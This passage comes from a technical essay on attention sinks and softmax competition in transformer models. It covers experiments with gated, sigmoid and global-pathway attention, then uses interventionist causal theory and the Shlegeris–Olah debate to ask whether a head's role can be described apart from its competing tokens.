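The evidence on sigmoid and ReLU attention is similar but includes less about performance. According to Zuhri and colleagues, Gu and colleagues found that removing normalization reduces sinks and restoring it brings them back. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's theorem for ReLU attention and with the 7-billion-parameter comparison by Varre and colleagues, in which the sigmoid model had less concentrated attention. Sigmoid attention can be unstable early in training, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the size of its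 outputs. With 1,000 tokens, scores near zero and no bias, every weight is about 0.5, so the head outputs roughly 500 times the average value. Adding a bias of $-\log n$ to the scores, where $n$ is the number of tokens, lowers each weight to about 0.001.

### Vision transformers with a gate

Removing one kind of sink can increase another. Fesser and colleagues trained four large vision transformers from scratch on ImageNet photographs for 50 epochs, without labels. One was an ordinary softmax model, one had gated attention, and two had a new component called a global pathway, one of them together with a gate.

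The global pathway replaces broadcasting through a sink. In each layer it scores every token, takes a softmax-weighted average of the tokens, and adds the result to each token, multiplied by a gate which that token controls. Because the averaged vector belongs to no position, it can't show up as a sink in the attention map. Tokens still compete for a share of the average because it uses softmax, but only once per layer instead of once per query position in every head.

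A model with this pathway does not necessarily use it. On the constructed broadcast task, the source token's attention in the second layer was as high with the pathway as without it, at 0.91. Fesser and colleagues therefore penalized the part of the attention output that is the same for all tokens. The highest attention on any token then fell to 0.06, while the error stayed about the same. In a version of the task where every token received the shared vector equally, removing the second layer's attention output left the error at 0.365, but removing the global pathway raised it to 1.654.

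In the vision transformers, they counted a head as having a sink if at least 90 percent of query positions put at least half of their attention on the same token. They kept the cut-off for no-op sinks from the pretrained models, but counted any sink whose value vector had at least half the usual length as a broadcast sink. To measure quality, they trained simple classifiers on the models' vectors, one to recognise ImageNet categories and two to label regions of images in the ADE20K and Pascal VOC datasets. The region scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones.

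| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, but the number of broadcast sinks rose about fortyfold. Adding the global pathway and penalty cut that number by 86 percent. The model with the fewest sinks performed worst on all three tests, so counting sinks is a poor way to judge a model.

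The decrease in no-op sinks is small in absolute terms because there were few to begin with. The ordinary model had 0.45 sinks of any kind per image, across 368 heads. When Fesser and colleagues required every query position to put at least half of its attention on the sink, the ordinary model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so there were almost none for the gate to remove. Broadcast sinks still increased under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

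Even so, some of the new broadcast sinks may not broadcast anything. The counting rule uses attention weights and value lengths but not the gate. A head that the gate has silenced can attend to a token with a long value without affecting the output, and the rule would still count that token as a broadcast sink.

The effect of the global pathway is also uncertain. Fesser and colleagues trained one model of each kind, and the two with the pathway started with a larger scale on each layer's contribution (1.0 instead of 0.0001). They didn't train the ordinary or gated models with the larger scale, so the change in scale could account for part of the drop from 3.80 to 0.53.

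They also tested registers, extra learned tokens that the model can attend to but discards at the end. Registers leave softmax unchanged and give sinks another place to form. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, the registers took over most of the sink attention, and most of the resulting sinks had small values. In a separate set of models, trained for 100 epochs with three random seeds each, registers raised the ADE20K score from 0.166 to 0.187 and left ImageNet accuracy at about 69.4 percent. Gates on each entry of the output did about as well (0.186), and combining them with registers raised the score to 0.200.

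### Sinks as a way of rescaling

Qiu and colleagues argue that sinks can scale down a head's output as well as switch the head off. Raising the score of a sink whose value vector is close to zero shortens the head's output without changing its direction. With a sink weight of 0.9, the output is a tenth as long as it would be if the sink were masked.

Qiu and colleagues find a similar effect in the residual stream. The rescaling before each layer divides every entry by the vector's root mean square, so one very large entry shrinks the others. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) stays the same, but (10, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). In trained models, a few fixed entries, which they call residual sinks, are very large for almost every token. After rescaling, the model multiplies these entries by a very small learned weight (0.006 in one case, where the average weight is about 1), so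 they shrink the other entries but contribute little themselves.

If models need this rescaling, removing it should make training worse. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. In one test, they clipped large activations. In another, they replaced the rescaling step with Dynamic Tanh, a function that acts on each entry separately, so no entry can shrink another.

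| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Linear attention, without normalization across tokens | 510 | 1.933 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic Tanh with gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
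| Dynamic Tanh with gates on both | 53 | 1.969 |

The clipping results support the argument best. Without a gate, clipping activations at 100 made training diverge, but a gated model trained almost normally with activations clipped at 10. A gate can apparently serve the same function as the large activations. In the Dynamic Tanh results, the loss similarly approaches the original as gates replace the lost rescaling.

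These results are weaker evidence that models need sinks in attention. Replacing the rescaling step in the residual stream increased loss by far the most, not removing softmax. Linear attention, which does not normalize across tokens and so does not need a sink for rescaling, ended with a lower loss than softmax. But linear attention also differs from softmax in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing normalization.

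Qiu and colleagues' Dynamic Tanh result conflicts with that of Sun and colleagues, who made the same replacement in a 7-billion-parameter model without raising its perplexity. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues' model diverged at the standard rate and trained only at about a ninth of it, while Sun and colleagues used a low rate for all their main comparisons. If so, Dynamic Tanh may mainly make training unstable at high learning rates. Sun and colleagues' model also kept its sinks, so it could still rescale its attention outputs.

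### What comparing two trained models can show

Retraining a model with a different attention rule intervenes on the training process. It can show that softmax affects whether sinks form, but not what a particular sink does in a particular model, because every weight differs between the two networks. For example, Zuhri and colleagues illustrate the effect of Softpick with head 4 of layer 10, which has a clear sink in the softmax model and outputs nothing on some texts in the Softpick model. But there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in separately trained models.

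The intervention is also rarely surgical in Woodward's sense, because other things change along with the attention rule. The gates in Fesser and colleagues' vision transformer added 25 million parameters, and Qiu and colleagues could train some of their models only at a lower learning rate. A difference in performance could come from the new rule or from these other changes. Retrained models can also learn another way to do the same job, as the gated vision transformer may have done with its broadcast sinks. A model that performs well without sinks therefore doesn't show that sinks are useless in a softmax model, where masking them can still seriously harm performance.

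These studies report attention sinks, activations, loss and accuracy, but none measured whether interventions stay more local in models without a shared denominator. A direct test would be to train a softmax model and a sigmoid model of the same size on the same text, mask the same tokens in both, and compare how much the attention of other heads and the final output change. Models with Softpick or gated attention would not be suitable, because their tokens still compete for attention.

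Masking a token in a sigmoid head leaves the head's other weights unchanged, but it still changes the head's output, which can shift attention in later heads. If an earlier head stops writing "Mary", a later sigmoid head may start attending to "Mary", though it would not have to attend less to "John". The rescaling of the residual stream would also still make the effects of different parts depend on one another, because its denominator is shared across the entries of a vector instead of across tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether these effects are small compared with redistribution inside a softmax.

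## Whether a head's role can be stated apart from its competitors

Under sigmoid attention, we can describe how a token's weight depends on its score without mentioning the other tokens, except perhaps their number. Softmax makes this harder, and how much harder depends on whether we are describing an attention weight, a score, the head's whole computation or its behaviour on certain texts.

### Why attention weights cannot vary separately

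Independent fixability requires that interventions can set each variable to any value it could take individually, whatever values the others have. An attention weight can take any value between 0 and 1, but "France" and "capital" cannot both have a weight of 0.9 at the same query position, so the weights fail the condition.

Two variables can be mathematically linked and still pass the test. Woodward gives the example of a particle's position and momentum. Momentum is mass times the rate at which position changes, but any position is compatible with any momentum, so the two pass. Attention weights fail because each one is by definition a share of the same total. So when the weight on "France" falls and the weight on "capital" rises, both changes result from a change in some score, and the first does not cause the second.

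Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, discusses an old puzzle about calculation and causation. One can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, or the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain the height. An experiment can show this, because shortening the pole changes the shadow, but changing the shadow by blocking the light with a barrier does not change the pole.

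Any attention weight can be calculated by subtracting the others from one, but no experiment could show that one weight causes another. In Woodward's view, an intervention on X with respect to Y is possible only if it acts on X through a relationship distinct from the one between X and Y. Changing a score changes the sum in the softmax denominator, which changes all the weights at once, so there is no separate step from one weight to another.

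A programmer can overwrite the weights after the softmax and set two of them to 0.9. Value zeroing has the same effect as overwriting one token's weight with zero and leaving the others alone. The overwritten numbers can vary independently, and each has its own effect on the head's output, but they are no longer shares of attention. Changing them doesn't show what the head would have done if it had attended less to "France".

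Geiger and colleagues describe two properties that make hard interventions modular. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable cancels the first. Setting attention scores has both properties. Setting one token's share of attention and rescaling the other shares to keep the total at one lacks the first, because the order changes the result. For example, suppose a head gives "France", "capital" and "of" scores of 5, 1 and 0, and an experimenter sets the shares of "France" and "capital" to 0.5, one after the other. The share of "of" ends at about 0.11 if "France" is set first and about 0.003 if "capital" is set first.

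| Order | "France" | "capital" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" first, then "capital" | 0.394 | 0.500 | 0.106 |
| "capital" first, then "France" | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.003 |

The two orders give different results because the second step undoes part of the first. An instruction to set both shares to 0.5 is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the order or the share for "of".

An experimenter can fix the whole row of attention weights at any values that sum to one, whatever the scores are. The row can therefore be both an effect of the scores and a cause of the output, even though its individual weights are not distinct enough to cause one another.

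### Test cases

A good description of a token's or head's role should predict the effect of changing the head or its input. The table lists seven such changes for testing descriptions. The first three use the head above, where "France", "capital" and "of" have values of 2, 1 and 0 for their push towards "Paris". The next two replace "France" with a sink, an opening token that also has a score of 5 but a value of zero. The last two use head 1 from the four-string task, with scores of 5 for B, −5 for A and Q, and 0 for C, and the output is the push towards T.

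| Head | Change | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" head | Zero the value of "France" | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| "France" head | Mask "France" | 1.97 | 0.73 |
| "France" head | Add a token with a score of 5 and a value of zero | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Sink head | Zero the sink's value | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sink head | Mask the sink | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Head 1 on BCQ | Mask B | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Head 1 on BCQ | Replace B with A | 0.01 | 0.99 |

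### The weight on a token

The simplest description of a token's contribution is its weight times its value. "France" has a weight of 0.976 and a value of 2, so it contributes 1.95. This correctly predicts both results of zeroing a value. It also predicts the result of replacing a value with another, as long as the weights stay the same.

The contributions give the wrong prediction for the other five changes. Subtracting the 1.95 contributed by "France" would give an output of 0.02 when that token is masked, but the output is 0.73. The sink and the letter B both have a value of zero, so they contribute nothing, but masking either one greatly increases the output. The contribution of 1.95 also doesn't show that adding a token from which the head copies nothing will halve the output.

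This description is fair as an account of one run, in which exactly 1.95 of the output came from "France". It does not reliably predict what the head would do with a different amount of attention on "France".

An experimenter could lower the weight of "France" to 0.5 by lowering its score, raising the score of "capital" or raising the score of "of". The head's output would then be 1.37, 1.50 or 1.01 respectively. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines types that affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which type rises. The paper calls such a manipulation ambiguous and considers total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause in this kind of study. For attention, stating where the lost weight goes removes the ambiguity, but that requires naming the competitors.

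### Scores and their ratios

Scores vary independently, and the ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores. In head 1, C gets 148 times as much attention as Q whether the string starts with A or B. In the "France" head, "capital" gets 2.72 times as much as "of", and they still divide the attention in that ratio after someone masks "France".

A ratio cannot predict the amounts, though. C outscores Q by the same margin on ACQ, where head 1 raises T, and on BCQ, where head 1 does almost nothing, so the margin alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

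One remedy is to list all the scores, which together determine every weight. But a single score has no meaning by itself, because only the differences between scores affect the weights. Measuring every score against one reference token fixes this. With "of" as the reference, "France" has a relative score of 5 and "capital" a relative score of 1. An experimenter can set these two numbers to any values independently, and together they determine all three weights. When the score of "France" changes, the relative score of "capital" stays the same, whereas its row-centred score, which subtracts the average, changes.

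Measuring scores relative to one competitor has the drawback of making that competitor part of the description. If "of" is the reference, raising its score by 2 lowers the relative scores of "France" and "capital" by 2, although nothing about those tokens has changed. The opening token is a convenient reference only where its own score stays the same.

### The whole head as one mechanism

A third option is to treat the whole head, including the softmax, as a single mechanism. Its input is the list of residual stream vectors the head can read, and its output is the vector the head writes. This description predicts all seven results, since it includes every score and value. It also stays the same after each change, because no change alters the head's matrices or the softmax formula.

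A fair complaint is that this only restates what the network computes. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model in this sense, but that these facts don't make its behaviour understandable. A useful description has to be shorter than the computation and still make the right predictions.

A head's formula does allow a shorter description. Pick one token $k$ and combine all its competitors into a single one:

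$$o = a_k v_k + (1 - a_k)\, m_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_k - L_k)}}$$

Here $m_k$ is the head's output when token $k$ is masked, and $L_k$ is the score at which token $k$ would get half of the attention. For "France", the competitors "capital" and "of" act exactly like one token with a score of 1.31 and a value of 0.73, even if the score or value of "France" changes. If "France" has a score of 1.31, it gets half of the attention and the output is 1.37. Masking "France" gives an output of 0.73.

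Woodward calls this kind of summary conditional independence. Stable atoms could not exist without nuclear forces, but once chemists know a few quantities such as a nucleus's mass and charge, they can ignore almost everything else that happens inside it. Similarly, a text may contain thousands of competing tokens, but one score and one value vector capture everything about them that matters for the role of token $k$ in that head at that query position.

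Both $L_k$ and $m_k$ are necessary in the summary. If the scores of "capital" and "of" were swapped, $L_k$ would still be 1.31, but $m_k$ would be 0.27 instead of 0.73, so masking "France" would leave a much smaller output.

One can state a token's role without naming its competitors, but one still has to measure them. The measurement has to be repeated for each head and query position, and it stops being correct as soon as a competitor's score or value changes. If scores or values change often, a rule that names competitors can be more useful. For head 1, such a rule would be "copy nothing if B is present; otherwise raise T for C and F for D".

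### A stated range of inputs

One can also describe what a head does on a particular set of texts. On strings that start with A, head 1 raises T for C and F for D. This rule doesn't involve B, and it predicts the output on those strings to within about 1 percent. It also correctly predicts that replacing B with A in BCQ makes the head raise T, because the new string starts with A.

The description "C raises T on strings that start with A" holds only because those strings exclude B, the competitor that matters. It is another way of saying "C raises T when B is absent", even though it doesn't mention B. For an ordinary language model, a phrase such as "on news articles" may exclude thousands of possible competitors that no one has listed.

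Masking can also take a head outside the range its description covers. Masking B on BCQ leaves head 1 with only C and Q to attend to, which is not one of the four strings. A description based only on those strings does not cover this case, so the case cannot test it. Similarly, if researchers have observed a language model head only on ordinary text, masking its sink may force it to divide its attention in a way that ordinary text never produces.

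A description of a head can be useful even if it holds only under certain conditions, but those conditions have to be part of the claim, and someone has to check them. For example, the original description of the multiple-choice head in Claude 3.5 Haiku did not fit the other texts on which the head was active.

### Affinities and blocking

The AI researchers Buck Shlegeris and Chris Olah have disagreed about what kind of description counts as understanding a head. Olah co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which says that one-layer models without MLPs can be rewritten so that every parameter is understandable, and compares this to understanding a very large linear regression by looking at its weights.

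Shlegeris disputes the claim. He thinks understanding a parameter means being able to tell what role it plays without learning more about the other parameters or the data. The four-string heads fail this standard. B has a high score in head 1 because the head must not attend to C or D after a B, and nobody could work that out from B's score and value alone. He concludes that researchers should accept that a model's workings depend on its data, and he is sceptical of methods that try to avoid this dependence. He also says he has seen no persuasive evidence on whether descriptions in terms of separate token rules are useful in practice.

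Olah accepts the example and calls the effect competition between skip-trigrams. He compares attention scores to the binding affinities of proteins. A protein still has an affinity for another when a third protein with a higher affinity blocks the binding. Likewise, when B takes nearly all the attention in head 1, C still has a score of 0, and the head would still copy T from C if it attended there. Olah knew that skip-trigrams compete, but he had not realized that competition could produce behaviour like that of the four-string heads.

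He then distinguishes two accounts of the same system. A global account is a table of affinities. An account tied to a distribution, meaning a particular range of inputs, is a table of which proteins block which others in practice. The global account is harder to use because there are many possible combinations to consider, but it can predict behaviour in unusual conditions. The account tied to a distribution identifies what matters in practice but may fail elsewhere. One can derive it from the global account by specifying which proteins occur together.

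Olah prefers global accounts because he wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those that researchers have tested. He once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and found some interesting patterns. On the full range of training text, the parts he had studied also did other things, which were often their main function. He still sees a use for data, and compares studying a model's behaviour on data to watching a program run while trying to work out its code. Data also help to separate useful behaviour from accidents, such as a head that raises the probability of "keep … in bay" because it also raises that of "keep … at bay".

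The test cases support part of each position. Olah is right that a head's scores are real properties that survive competition, because an experimenter can set each score separately and the difference between two scores predicts the ratio of their attention weights. Shlegeris is also right that nobody can predict what the head will do from a single score. They disagree mainly about whether having the full table of scores counts as understanding the head. Head 1's table has five entries, and anyone who reads them all can see that B blocks C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a head in a one-layer transformer has 2.5 billion scores, and the number of possible sets of competitors is vastly larger. A reader could answer any question about blocking from that table, but would still need to know which tokens occur together to decide which questions to ask.

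Olah's analogy also works best in the first layer, where two tokens at given positions always have the same score. In later layers, the queries and keys contain information from the rest of the text, so two words have no fixed affinity. Researchers can look for affinities between features instead, as Kamath and colleagues did. Those features also compete through the softmax, and an autoencoder captures only part of them.

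### Heads as components

*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, gives conditions for treating a group of internal quantities in any neural network as one component of a simplified account. Each component must correspond to its own set of quantities, and the sets must not overlap. Intervening on the network and translating the result into the simplified account must also give the same answer as intervening on the simplified account directly.

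Heads meet the first condition easily. Each one has its own queries, keys, scores, weights and values, so a researcher can assign them all to one component whose value is the head's output. Dividing a head by token is harder, because every weight depends on the same softmax sum, which cannot belong to several components at once. A researcher can leave the sum out of the account, but then each token's component takes every other token's score as an input.

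One of Geiger and colleagues' examples shows how merging variables can help. A small network computes the larger of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Two of its internal units respond to the difference between the numbers, and only one of the two can be positive at a time. The simplified account replaces them with a single variable $y$, which is 1 if $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$ and 0 otherwise. The output is then

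$$y\,x_1 + (1 - y)\,x_2$$

This has the same form as the output of a head that attends to two tokens, with $y$ as the attention weight of the first. We can ask what the choice between the two units causes, instead of what each unit causes while the other stays fixed. In a saturated head, a variable with only a few values may be enough to describe the choice. For example, Head 1 almost always attends to B, C or D, so a variable with three values describes its attention nearly as well as the exact weights do.

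Whether the simplified account meets the second condition depends on the claim. "This head raises T" would fail on BCQ, but "this head computes its output from these vectors by this formula" meets the condition by construction. A head is also not always the right unit, because Geiger and colleagues expect a model's concepts to be spread over overlapping sets of its internal quantities. In the four-string task, head 1 covers only strings that start with A and head 2 only those that start with B, so neither completes the task alone.

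### Network or choice of variables

If heads' roles can't be fixed independently because we describe heads by their weights, choosing better variables might help, but without limits on the choice, almost any account can be made to fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also tested this on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They set a language model's internal quantities to the values they would have on another input, made the matching change in an algorithm for the task, and measured how often the model and the algorithm gave the same answer. With sufficiently flexible maps, models with random, untrained weights matched the algorithm 100 percent of the time.

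The problem does not arise if the maps are restricted, for example to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues therefore conclude that such a match means little without an assumption about how the model represents information. The changes of variable discussed here are much more limited and do not involve fitting a map to data. Relative scores come from subtracting one score from the others, and treating the head as a whole only groups quantities the network already computes. A trained map that seemed to give every token a role independent of its competitors would deserve more suspicion.

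Choosing variables also means choosing what to hold fixed. Some philosophers argue that mental states cannot cause behaviour because the underlying brain states already fully cause it. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed when assessing a causal claim. It is a similar mistake to ask what a change in attention to "France" causes while all the other weights stay the same, which is impossible because softmax weights must sum to one. The score of "France" can change while the other scores stay the same, and the softmax formula gives the effect.

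Whether modularity fails inside a head therefore depends on the choice of variables. Scores can be changed one at a time without altering the rule that turns them into weights. Whole heads are also modular, because replacing one head's output with zeros leaves every other head's matrices unchanged. When later heads shift their attention in response, as in self-repair, they apply the same rule to a different input.

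A head uses the same matrices at every query position, so editing them changes how the head works throughout the text. To change how it works at only one position, an experimenter has to alter the computation there while the model is running.

However, no choice of variables removes the dependence of one token's effect on the others, because that dependence is a property of the network. Modular causes, which can be changed separately, can still interact. For example, a gardener can change a plant's water and light separately, but extra water helps more when the plant has enough light. Similarly, an experimenter can set the score of "France" without changing any other score, but how much this changes the output depends on the tokens that gain or lose attention as a result.
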